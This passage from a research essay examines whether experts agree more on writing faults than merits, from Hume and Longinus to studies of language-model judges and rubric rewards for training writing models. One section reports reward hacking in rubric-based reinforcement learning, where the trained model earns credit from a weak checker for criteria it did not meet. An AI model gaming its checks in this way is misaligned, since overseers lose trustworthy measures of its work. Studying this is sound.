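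These examples differ mainly in how far apart the writers are in quality. Hume accepted that differing tastes could be equally good when the works were close, as Ovid's and Horace's are. Readers might disagree just as blamelessly over two translators as bad as Ogilby. Hume's other example of an obvious gap was Addison's superiority to Bunyan, but many critics would now rank Bunyan higher.

Hume thought critics agree no more about faults than about merits. They all praise elegance and condemn affectation, but those words already express approval or disapproval, so anyone who speaks the language has to use them that way. The agreement disappears when critics discuss particular passages, whether to blame or to praise them. For example, two editors who both hate purple prose can disagree about which paragraphs are purple.

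Two experts can agree that a work is good, name different faults in it, and both be right. Hume illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste the same barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Likewise, writers who edit the same paragraph and mark different phrases may each be finding only some of its flaws.

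Hume also noticed that readers differ in how they weigh faults against merits. One reader is sensitive to every blemish, while another forgives twenty absurdities for a single moving passage, and Hume considered both preferences innocent. Readers of the second kind don't require a work to meet a minimum standard. They enjoy the Italian poet Ariosto for his clear expression and varied invention, even though Hume thought his stories incoherent.

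Longinus argued in *Whether Excellence with Faults is Better than Faultless Mediocrity*, a chapter of *On the Sublime*, that great writers are especially likely to make mistakes. Writers who attempt little can avoid errors that more ambitious writers will sometimes make. He found lapses in Homer and none in Apollonius of Rhodes, but thought anyone would rather be Homer. He also valued Sophocles' *Oedipus* above all the smooth tragedies of Ion of Chios together. Ranking these writers by how few faults they have would put Apollonius above Homer and Ion above Sophocles.

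The argument works only if readers already agree that Homer and Sophocles are greater, and Longinus thought that any sane person would. Hume pointed out that people had admired Homer for two thousand years. Both assumed a good deal of agreement about excellence. Homer's reputation isn't strong evidence of such agreement, since it combines the verdicts of many generations and most readers know it before they open the book. Readers can't check the comparison with Ion, because only fragments of his work survive.

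Longinus suggested two reasons why people might agree more easily about faults than about merits. One is that they remember mistakes longer than fine things. The other, from a later chapter, is that correctness depends mostly on technique, while greatness depends mostly on natural talent. Teachers can pass on technique, so students of the same teachers may learn to object to the same errors.

### Whether a feature is always a fault

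Experts might also agree more about faults than about merits if some features were bad wherever they occurred, while the value of a merit depended on its context. *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons* (Jovanović, 2015) reviews a long philosophical debate about whether any feature has a fixed value. Monroe Beardsley thought that unity, complexity and intensity of expression always improve a work. Frank Sibley replied that the parts of a work affect one another unpredictably, so even unity can make a work worse.

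Sibley nevertheless thought that some features count for or against a work unless something reverses them. A critic can call a novel good because it is true to life, or bad because its characters are stereotypes, without having to explain why that matters. A critic who says that tragic elements spoil *The Merchant of Venice* has to explain why, since tragic force is usually a strength. Other features, such as the slowness of a melody, are neutral, and a critic always has to explain why they help or hurt.

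Philosophers still dispute whether this makes Sibley a generalist, someone who thinks that critical reasons must apply beyond a single work. Bergqvist (2010), in *Why Sibley is Not a Generalist After All*, argued that it doesn't, and Kirwin (2011), in *Why Sibley Is (Probably) Not a Particularist After All*, replied that the label "particularist" was at least open to question. The answer matters little here because Sibley treated merits and faults alike. An asymmetry would arise only if context reversed merits more often than faults, and nothing in Sibley's view implies that it does. Beardsley's three features with a fixed value are all merits.

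Some of the apparent agreement may also come from the words researchers use to describe faults. Jovanović argues that calling a story psychologically subtle implies praise, although the speaker can then withdraw it. "Cliché" and "padded" imply blame in the same way, so researchers who ask experts to mark clichés have already implied that the marked phrases are bad. A neutral term, such as "repetition" or "sentence fragment", leaves the experts free to decide whether what they mark is a fault.

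Repetition in a recipe wastes the cook's time, but in a story about a shop, "Nobody came on Monday. Nobody came on Tuesday" might make a reader feel how long the week was. Two editors could both notice the repetition and still disagree about whether to keep the second sentence.

The ranking in the example with three texts also changes if one judge likes a device that another dislikes. Suppose the second score measures how ornate the prose is, and one judge dislikes ornament enough to subtract that score from the score for ideas. A then gets 4, B gets −4 and C gets 0, so B is last instead of C.

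### Passages that reviewers loved and Myers hated

This kind of disagreement became public in 2001, when *The Atlantic* published *A Reader's Manifesto*, B. R. Myers's attack on five acclaimed American novelists. Panickssery (2024) points out in *Excerpts from "A Reader's Manifesto"* that Myers criticized only passages that reviewers had singled out as unusually good.

Myers and the critic Frederick Karl both noticed Annie Proulx's sentence fragments but drew opposite conclusions about them. *Postmodern Prose Style*, a page of criticism on Proulx, reprints their comments. Karl thought the fragments struck the reader like darts and found Proulx's comments incisive. Myers quoted lines such as "Fired, cabdriver, rehired" and called the style an ugly "telegraphese".

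Critics sometimes disagreed about exactly the same words, though in other cases they could have been describing different parts of the books. In a passage from Proulx's *Accordion Crimes*, a woman whose arms have just been cut off stands looking at the barn's paint and at swallows catching insects. Walter Kendrick, reviewing the novel for *The New York Times*, called it "brilliant prose", while Myers thought it implausible and possibly in bad taste. Another reviewer at the same newspaper and one at *Time* praised a very long sentence about a truck journey. Myers liked its image of rain that never reaches the ground, but complained that Proulx had described a dull drive as breathlessly as the woman's accident.

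That complaint is about context rather than ornate prose in general. Myers would have welcomed a revival of the elaborate style of Virginia Woolf and James Joyce.

The dispute counts against the marking version of the claim, since professional reviewers admired what Myers marked as flawed. But we can't tell from it how often experts disagree like this, because Myers chose to attack passages that were known to have admirers. Myers was also not an expert in the usual sense. According to the Complete Review's *Considering B.R.Myers' Reader's Manifesto* (2001), the magazine's editor introduced Myers as a reader who had never published literary criticism.

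Critics who replied to Myers only partly agreed with him about the faults. In Salon's *Sentenced to death* (2001), Laura Miller also found David Guterson's prose murky, but she disagreed strongly about Don DeLillo and saw nothing outrageous in a phrase by Proulx that Myers had called incomprehensible. Miller concluded that the dispute showed "how slippery the notion of excellent prose is", though it also showed that the notion of bad prose is slippery. The Complete Review thought Myers was about half right, but admitted it was easily persuaded because it had never much liked these authors.

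Miller's better argument was about how much sentences matter. He considered Theodore Dreiser a much better novelist than DeLillo, even though Dreiser wrote clumsy prose and DeLillo's sentences are far better. A critic could therefore accept all of Myers's objections to a writer's sentences and still admire the novels. This argument fits both Longinus and the idea of private weights, and it doesn't depend on agreement about which sentences are bad.

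### Rival accounts

The psychologists Hans Alves, Alex Koch and Christian Unkelbach argued in *Why Good Is More Alike Than Bad* (2017) that good things resemble one another more than bad things do. On many scales the good range lies in the middle, with a bad range on each side. For instance, sentences can be too short or too long, and descriptions can be too sparse or too detailed.

If good writing lies between extremes, editors could agree about extreme faults even if their ideals differ. For example, an editor who likes sentences to average 15 words and one who prefers 22 will both object to an average of 4 or 60, but they will disagree about a text that averages 18. This is a weak account of excellence, though, because outstanding writers often go to extremes. It also suggests the reverse of the reasons version, because if faults are more varied than merits, two editors who reject the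 same story have more possible reasons for doing so, and their reasons should match less often than those of two editors who accept it.

Common training is a simpler explanation. The two professors who agreed closely about coherence had practiced together first, and magazine editors follow house styles that specify which constructions to change. But training can create agreement about merits too. The MFA-trained writers who compared human and machine excerpts agreed fairly well about which was better, and Miller complained that critics who write fiction share an excessive admiration for beautiful sentences. Training would make experts agree more about faults than about merits only if their teachers and employers had spent more effort on faults.

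Experts' verdicts may also depend on who they think wrote the text. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 styles. They chose 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models picked the version that better matched the intended style. Some saw no author's name, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

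| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the share choosing GPT-4's version by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among the models. The participants were not literary experts, so the effect on editors or critics could be larger or smaller.

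One exercise was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", but GPT-4 used the letter nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose its version when it was correctly labelled, and six of 33 chose it when they thought a human had written it. People evidently didn't excuse the broken rule for a human author, although the groups are too small to show that they became stricter. The models chose GPT-4's version more often when it was labelled as human-written, despite the broken rule, in 23 of 36 choices compared with 11 of 38 under the correct label.

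Haverals and Martin also compared the reasons that 14 models gave for the same pair of texts under correct and swapped labels (the people gave no reasons). When a model discussed rule-following both times, its argument switched to favoring the other text in 30.1% of cases, compared with 13.1% for novelty and 9.0% for clarity. If labels mainly affected judgments of merit, arguments about novelty should have switched more often than arguments about rules. However, the models wrote these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not reflect how the models chose.

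The author's identity can't explain agreement in studies that hid it, such as the one that mixed *New Yorker* stories with machine-written ones. It may well affect reviewers, who know whose book they are reading. Shared prejudices will make them agree more, and opposite prejudices less. The tense slip in "Marta unlocked the shop at six and hangs her coat" looks like a mistake in an unknown writer's work, but reviewers might think it deliberate in a prize-winner's novel.

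### How to tell the accounts apart

Each explanation predicts something that the others don't:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Private weights | Experts agree on separate qualities, and their overall verdicts converge when researchers apply one set of weights to all their scores | Experts disagree just as much about the separate qualities |
| Shared minimum | Experts reject a text with a serious fault however good the rest is | Some experts accept it for its merits |
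| Effects of context | Moving a device to another text changes verdicts on merits more often than verdicts on faults | Both kinds of verdict change equally often |
| More varied faults | Experts give more varied reasons for rejecting texts than for accepting them | Reasons for accepting are at least as varied |
| Common training | Agreement on faults falls more than agreement on merits when experts come from different schools and publishers | Agreement on faults is just as high among experts with different training |
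| Author's identity | Hiding authors' names removes the asymmetry | The asymmetry remains when no one knows the authors |

A single study could test several of these predictions. Editors from different publishers would read unsigned texts, score each quality, give an overall verdict and explain it. Some editors would also see the author's name. The weak texts would have to differ from one another in the same ways as the strong ones, with pairs like E and F alongside pairs like A and B. If experts disagreed about E and F as often as about A and B, any asymmetry in ordinary piles of manuscripts would most likely come from the mixture of texts.

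## How model judges perform on faults and on merits

A model judge that agrees with an editor on only 60% of pairs of stories may be missing something the editor sees, or it may be doing as well as a second editor would, because editors disagree about which stories are better. Most published scores for model judges don't separate these two causes, so a low score on merits doesn't by itself show that models can't recognize merit.

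### The expert ceiling

Suppose experts read pairs of texts and choose the better text in each. Call the choice that most such experts would make the majority view, and let each expert side with it with probability $p$. Two experts agree if both take the majority view or both reject it, so the share of pairs on which they agree is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

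The best a judge can do is pick the majority view every time, and it would then match a single expert with probability $p$, the expert ceiling. The ceiling is 0.95 if experts agree on 90% of pairs and 0.72 if they agree on 60%. The undergraduates who compared machine-written stories agreed 51.9% of the time, which puts their ceiling at about 0.60, so a model that matched one of them on 58% of pairs would be close to the ceiling.

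The formula assumes that experts decide independently, that they never call a tie, and that every pair is equally hard. The last assumption is the least realistic. If experts are unanimous on a fifth of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two experts still agree on 60% of pairs. But the best possible judge also matches an expert on only 60% of pairs, because no judge can predict which way an expert will go on the even splits. The true ceiling therefore lies between $a$ and $p$. It is higher when researchers compare the judge with the majority vote of three experts. With 60% agreement and equally hard pairs, it rises from 72% to 81%.

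Disagreement among experts pulls a judge's score toward 50% but not below it. A judge that scores well below 50% can tell the texts apart but usually picks the ones that experts like less.

Ratings have a similar ceiling. A judge's correlation with the average of several people's ratings can't exceed the square root of that average's reliability. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people and an automated judge rated the same 100 pieces by language models. The ceilings below come from the pooling formula, with alpha used in place of the correlation between two raters.

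| Quality | Agreement between raters (alpha) | Ceiling for a judge | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Genre effectiveness | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Characterization | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Originality | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

The judge seems to do worse on originality than on craft, but the raters hardly agreed about originality, and that alone could account for the lower score. Two of the judge's correlations are above their ceilings, which is impossible in principle, but the calculation is only approximate because alpha counts differences in leniency as disagreement and correlations ignore them. The margin of error for originality is also wide (0.27 to 0.58). The judge falls short most clearly on genre effectiveness, which is neither purely a fault nor purely a merit.

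Other low scores are harder to interpret. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared model judges' scores for human-written stories with people's ratings, and found a rank correlation of 0.01 for how surprising the stories were. The judges may be unable to recognize a surprise, or readers may disagree about what is surprising. If two readers' ratings were also nearly unrelated, the 0.01 would be weak evidence that the models judge surprise badly.

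### Choosing between competent texts

The best-known evidence that models fail on merits comes from WritingPreferenceBench, which *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced. The benchmark has 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, ranging from poems and stories to product reviews. Twenty language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, wrote the texts. A program first removed the texts with serious errors of grammar or fact, about 15%. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish.

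The researchers tested seven reward models and 14 general-purpose language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Four of the reward models are scalar, meaning they output only a number. The other three write out their reasoning before they choose. The general-purpose models were zero-shot judges, given instructions but no examples or special training.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
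| Four scalar reward models | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% |
| Fourteen zero-shot judges | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (reasoning) | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and the zero-shot judges 53.9%. *Beyond Correctness* contrasts these averages with 81.8% for reward models that reason, and concludes that judging creative quality requires reasoning. But only one of the three reasoning reward models reached 81.8%, and only in English, while the other two scored between 50% and 63%. Reasoning didn't help the zero-shot judges, since OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, chose the annotators' favorite in 48.1% of the English pairs.

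The 52.7% average may also be wrong. Two scalar models from different developers have the same published English average and the same score in seven of the eight genres, probably because someone copied a row. Leaving one of them out raises the average only to 53.5%.

Disagreement among the annotators might explain such low scores. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, which is a weak filter because three votes between two texts always produce a majority unless someone calls a tie. They also required the two scores to differ by at least one point. The preferred English texts averaged 2.9 and the others 1.6, but that gap overstates how far the annotators agreed, since the researchers selected the pairs for it.

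The 81.8% is more informative, because no judge could have predicted so many of the labels if they had been mostly noise. The ceiling for the English pairs must therefore be at least about 82%. For it to be as low as 54%, any two annotators would have to agree on barely more than half of the pairs. Even if the successful model used a shortcut, such as choosing longer texts, the labels were predictable and most judges failed to predict them. The researchers describe the texts as matched for length, but the preferred English ones averaged 1,450 words and the others 840.

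The averages also hide large differences between judges. The margin of error for the 1,200 English pairs is about three points, so ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro (68.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (65.7%) clearly beat chance. On the 600 Chinese pairs, o3 scored clearly below chance, at 42.0%. Thirteen of the 14 zero-shot judges also agreed with the annotators on fewer than half of the English scripts. The published percentages imply that there were only about 23 scripts, but the consistency of the result suggests that the judges shared a preference that the annotators did not.

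*Beyond Correctness* concludes that current training teaches reward models to detect errors and not to recognize creative quality, but these results don't establish that. The researchers cite scores of 95% on an older test as evidence of error detection. That test covers safety, facts and following instructions, and has little to do with clichés or padding. Removing texts with serious errors also left other flaws in the remaining texts. The scoring guide assigns a 1 to texts that follow a rigid template or use awkward words, and the rejected English texts averaged between 1 and 2. The judges that missed the annotators' preferences were therefore missing some faults as well as some merits.

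Newer models have not done much better on these pairs. LongJudgeBench, the test of long texts by Chen and colleagues, includes 263 of them and shows each pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, agreed with the annotators 53% of the time. Models from 2026, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, reached 56% to 59%.

Some of these judges often reversed their verdict when the two texts were swapped. A judge that does this is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair adds half a point to its score regardless of how it rates the texts. If a judge reverses its verdict on a share $f$ of the pairs and agrees with the annotators on a share $s$ of the others, its overall score is $f/2 + (1-f)s$. The last column gives $s$, calculated from this formula.

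| Judge | Overall agreement | Pairs with a reversed verdict | Agreement on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 68% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar overall scores for different reasons. DeepSeek usually chose by position, but it agreed with the annotators 72% of the time on the roughly 100 pairs where its verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped. Kimi rarely changed its verdict when the order was swapped but still agreed with the annotators only slightly more often than chance, so its standards must have differed from theirs. The same is largely true of GPT-5.2 on the pairs where its verdict was stable.

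Rubrics barely changed the judges' average on creative writing, which stayed at about 58%, but raised their average on research reports from 55% to 71%. Chen and colleagues suggest that judges do better when a task has explicit criteria, which may be why rubrics helped more with reports than with creative writing.

### Finding faults

When asked to point out what was wrong with the LAMP paragraphs, the best models of 2024 matched a writer's marks somewhat less well than a second writer did, with an overlap of 46% compared with 57%. Yet this is the kind of task models would be expected to do best if they judged faults well and merits badly.

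Shaib and colleagues found that GPT-5, released in 2025, did little better than chance at deciding whether a text was slop. But the copy-editors whose judgments served as the correct answers hardly agreed with one another, so no judge could have scored much better than chance. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether GPT-5 can recognize bad writing.

For a fair comparison, the same model has to look for faults and merits in the same texts. Saakyan and colleagues gave models the passages in which professional writers had judged individual expressions. In one task, they asked the models to list the novel expressions, and in another, the expressions that did not fit their context. They scored each list from 0 to 100 with F1, which combines the share of the model's choices that a writer had also marked and the share of the writers' marks that the model found.

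Five models from 2025 seem to have been better at finding a merit (novel expressions) than a fault (ill-fitting ones). GPT-5 scored 41.3 on novel expressions and 13.5 on ill-fitting ones. Claude 4.1, Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as GPT-5 on each task, and smaller models that the researchers trained on the writers' judgments did worse. The writers agreed about equally often on novelty and on fit, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap between the two tasks.

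The gap may be smaller than it looks, however. Lists of randomly chosen expressions scored 9.6 for novelty and 2.3 for ill fit, so GPT-5 did about four times as well as guessing on novelty and about six times as well on ill fit. The writers had marked slightly more expressions as ill-fitting than as novel, so random guesses should have scored higher on ill fit. They scored lower, which suggests that something other than judgment, perhaps the length of the marked expressions, made the ill-fitting ones harder to match.

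Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5's lists could predict which of two passages expert writers preferred, using 450 comparisons from an earlier study. The experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 had found more novel expressions for its length. The number of ill-fitting expressions didn't predict the experts' choices, but it did predict those of ordinary users of LMArena, a website where people compare answers from different models. GPT-5's judgments of faults may therefore be closer to the public's than to the experts'.

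The novelty result is less impressive than it seems. Each pair the experts compared had one human passage and one machine passage, and the experts usually preferred the human one. GPT-5 may have found more novelty in human prose without being able to tell which of two human passages was better.

The reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained mainly on professional edits did about equally well on both kinds of judgment. When its score for a passage rose by a given amount, the odds that a writer would call an expression in the passage creative rose by 30%, and the odds that a writer would say an expression fit its context rose by 33%. Training on corrected flaws evidently gave the model some ability to identify passages with creative phrases, at least in a mixture of *New Yorker* fiction and weaker machine prose.

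### Judges that prefer machine prose

In the 2025 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, GPT-4o and o1 agreed with the experts far less than 50% of the time when they compared human and machine passages. Both models could therefore tell the two kinds of prose apart, but they usually chose the kind the experts had rejected.

Much newer models have shown the same preference in academic writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, from well-regarded computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. The same two models then compared the replacements with the originals, in both orders, and preferred the replacements in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote them and which judged. When the models scored the sections against a rubric that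 GPT-5.6 had helped design, they scored the replacement higher every time.

Li and colleagues assumed that the originals were better than the replacements and didn't ask experts to compare them. Experts did make such a comparison for literature reviews in *LitReview Arena* (2026), and ranked those by people above those by models. A Qwen model acting as judge did the reverse. For overall usefulness, it rated the human drafts 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490 on the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict who will win a game. A gap that large means the human drafts would almost never win. The judge agreed moderately well with the experts on whether a review covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.55), but much less well on structure and on whether the evidence supported the claims.

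The early rubrics in *Aligning Autoresearch* were long checklists of a paper's claims and results. Judges using them gave high scores to a replacement section that squeezed in a summary of the whole paper, and they took points off the original for leaving things out. Many editors would call such a summary padding. The judges were therefore rewarding a fault and overlooking something experts consider a merit, which is knowing what to leave out.

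Li and colleagues then had a model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics to raise the scores of human originals relative to the replacements. On papers not used for the revisions, the originals' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the replacements' fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The judge was Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 throughout. It could apparently recognize economy and selection once the rubric included them, so its earlier preference for the replacements came at least partly from the criteria.

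A rubric tuned to favor human writers might only detect signs of human authorship, so the researchers sorted the human papers by quality. The original sections beat GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in the best papers but by only 0.37 in the worst. If the rubrics had only detected human prose, the two margins should have been similar. The results also depended on the strength of the judge. With rubrics tuned in the same way for fiction, the smaller Qwen3.5-27B still put machine-written continuations above the human originals, while three stronger judges preferred the originals.

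One proposed explanation for this kind of bias is that training teaches a model to write predictable prose and to reward it when acting as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this by comparing two small open models, Zephyr (2023) and OLMo-2 (2024), before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Each has about seven billion parameters. The models' writing clearly became more predictable after training. The average surprise per word in their stories, as measured by another model, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and about 24% for Zephyr.

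When the models judged which of two stories was better, training raised their probability of choosing the more predictable one by less than one percentage point. The experiment used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The length and order of the stories influenced the trained judges more than the untrained ones.

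The wording of the question mattered far more than Nik Khah and Bahreini had expected. Before relying on any judge, they checked that it could tell a story from the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but when asked which was more creative, both untrained models passed and every trained one failed. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Larger models may not make this mistake, but a researcher who asks a judge only about creativity can't assume that it will detect even the most obvious faults.

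### Criteria that people share and models fail to convey

Models may also judge a quality badly because they can't describe it precisely enough for another model to apply. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher and colleagues tested this for 1,270 criteria in fields such as humor, creative writing and peer review. One model labels texts according to a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees only the texts and labels, and writes instructions to reproduce the labels. The first model then applies both the original and the reconstructed instructions to new texts. If the two sets of labels match, the first model has conveyed the criterion.

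They repeated this with 14 models from five families, ranging from 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, and estimated how success grows with ability. They set the standard for success at how well the best models conveyed simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. The models had reached this standard on 321 criteria and were still improving on 884. On the remaining 65, estimated success leveled off below the standard. Those 65, which included comic voice, were often about the author's identity or the community a text addresses. GPT-5.6, a much stronger model from 2026, also fell short on all 65.

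Human disagreement doesn't seem to be the reason. Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of how well people agree on these criteria for 37 of the 65. People agreed at least moderately on 28 of the 37 (76%). For example, trained annotators agreed well on whom a dark-humor meme targets (a kappa of 0.72). People agreed poorly on 53% of the 679 other criteria for which such studies existed. Models were therefore conveying, or on course to convey, many qualities that people often disagree about, including how funny a joke is.

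The comparison with people is loose because the earlier studies used different texts and sometimes different media, and a language model chose which study best matched each criterion. Success also shows only that two models interpreted a criterion the same way. They might, for example, share a definition of worldbuilding that novelists would reject.

The 65 difficult criteria don't divide neatly into faults and merits either. Models fell short on comic voice, where people could be expected to differ, but also on the target of satire, which is neither a fault nor a merit and on which people largely agree. Originality of premise, a merit, was difficult for models, and people agreed little on it (a kappa of 0.19). People agreed only slightly more on freedom from bias (0.21), the absence of a fault, yet it was among the criteria that models could convey or were on course to convey. Whether an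 editor can find a quality on the page predicts a model's difficulty better than whether the editor would call it a fault or a merit. A model can check a setup and punchline in the text, but recognizing a community's in-joke requires knowledge of that community.

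## What a list of agreed flaws can and cannot reward

A developer who doubts that anyone can score greatness reliably could still reward a writing model for avoiding faults. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Experts agree on what the flaws are.
2. A model judge can detect them.
3. Removing them improves the writing.
4. The score stays informative as the writing improves.

Experts agree on some flaws, especially after practicing on a narrow question such as whether a sentence follows from the ones before it. But they seem to agree about as much on merits, so agreement is no reason to list flaws instead of merits. A list of only the agreed flaws would also be short, because writers who mark the same phrase often disagree about what is wrong with it.

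Model judges miss some flaws, and training makes those misses matter more. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions while another model checked its answers against a list of criteria. Three stronger models then rechecked the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, all three rejected 39% of these judgments early in training and 65% by the end. With a better checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

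Something similar could happen with clichés. If a judge recognizes "raining cats and dogs" but overlooks "a silence that spoke volumes", training will replace the first with the second, so a judge that misses one cliché in five at the start may miss most of them by the end.

### Learning from repairs

Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing flaws improves machine prose. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to find and rewrite weak phrases, then had the models produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. They scored every version with WQRM, a writing quality reward model they had trained on professional edits. Three professional writers then ranked each draft, its highest-scoring edit, and a random edit that had scored at least as high as the draft.

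The average rank, where 1 is best, was 2.26 for the drafts, 2.09 for the random edits and 1.58 for the highest-scoring edits. A typical edit barely improved on the draft, and most of the gain came from choosing the highest-scoring of 20 edits. The writers preferred the text that WQRM scored higher 66% of the time, and 72% when the scores differed by more than a point. Removing flaws seems to help, but only if there is a way to distinguish good repairs from poor ones.

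A model trained on editors' corrections might also recognize strengths in writing, since editors add things as well as cut them. WQRM's agreement with human judges averaged 74% across the five datasets in a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons. The datasets differ greatly in size, and agreement falls to about 70% if every comparison counts equally. The table compares WQRM with OpenAI's o1, which had no training on edits, and with Pangram, a program that only detects machine writing.

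| Texts compared | WQRM | o1 | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine passages | 99.8% | 25.8% | 100% |
| Stories from the Torrance test study | 80.6% | 67.4% | 72.6% |
| Machine drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 39.8% | 56.5% |
| Two human passages | 67.3% | 68.7% | 47.3% |
| Two chatbot answers, judged by the public | 51.0% | 56.7% | 48.4% |

Pangram averages 65%, so a judge could get much of WQRM's score without assessing quality at all. The pairs of human passages are the best test of merit, because each sets a passage by an award-winning author against an imitation by a writer with MFA training. WQRM beat chance on these 300 pairs, but o1 did just as well. Seven versions of Llama trained on the same edits scored between 36% and 54%, so most did no better than chance. Training on repairs can apparently teach some models a little about merit, but not reliably.

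### When every story gets full marks

Suppose a rubric lists five flaws, and a story starts with five points and loses one for each flaw the judge finds. The writing model produces four stories for each prompt, and GRPO, the training algorithm, uses their scores to update the model.

| Stage of training | Scores | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, 2, 4, 5 | −1.26, −0.63, +0.63, +1.26 |
| Later | 4, 5, 5, 5 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |
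| Last | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

By the last stage, the four stories may range from dull to superb, but the model learns nothing from them because they all get full credit. The criteria are then saturated, which means they no longer distinguish between the sampled texts.

The row above it is arguably worse. One story contains a single cliché, and the push against it is stronger than any push in the early stage. If that story is the only one worth reading, training still makes the model less likely to write anything like it. Longinus's complaint about faultless mediocrity applies especially strongly to this reward.

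Saturation sets in gradually. If each story has a probability $q$ of avoiding every listed flaw, all $n$ stories in a group avoid them with probability $q^n$. When $q$ is 0.9, this happens in 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight. When $q$ reaches 0.99, the figures are 96% and 92%, so sampling more stories per group delays saturation but doesn't prevent it.

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) discarded tied groups and drew new ones. This saves computation but recovers no information about the stories that tied. Its rubrics also required at least ten possible scores on each criterion instead of a pass or fail. A finer scale can separate good texts that would all pass, provided the judge can tell a 9 from a 10.

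Rewriting the rubric may help only once. Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1, their stand-in for an expert, write new rubrics for the small model's judge as the stories changed. Four rounds recovered up to 35% of the possible improvement, but nearly all of that came before the second round, and the later rubrics saturated more easily.

### Replacing the criteria that stopped working

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced only the saturated criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts for animation and live action. It wrote eight scripts for each request, and a larger Qwen model scored them on every criterion. When all eight got full credit on a criterion, GPT-5.4 compared the scripts and wrote a replacement. The larger model then scored the same eight scripts on the new criterion before the training step.

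Tian and colleagues tried three kinds of replacement criteria. A flaw-focused criterion gave a script full credit if it lacked a named flaw, and less credit the worse the flaw was. A merit-focused criterion gave full credit if the script fully achieved a desired quality. The third kind combined the two.

In one case, all eight scripts included everything the request asked for, so the coverage criterion could not separate them. It was replaced with a criterion for whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script kept full credit, while another lost all of it because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

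GPT-5.4 scored the final scripts, written for 596 new requests, on twelve fixed questions about qualities such as coherence and dramatic effect. The results below are averages over four training runs.

| Replacement criteria | Score out of 100 | Gain over fixed rubric | Replacements that separated tied scripts | New criteria that saturated again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed rubric) | 71.98 | – | – | – |
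| Merit-focused | 73.96 | 1.98 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| Mixed | 74.63 | 2.65 | 76.4% | 36.3% |
| Flaw-focused | 75.80 | 3.82 | 78.2% | 24.5% |

The untrained model scored 63.66, so the fixed rubric had already produced about two thirds of the total improvement. Among the replacements, the flaw-focused ones did best, probably because each was based on a flaw in at least one script. A lenient judge may find a desired quality in all eight scripts. All eight would then already meet the new criterion, so it could not separate them.

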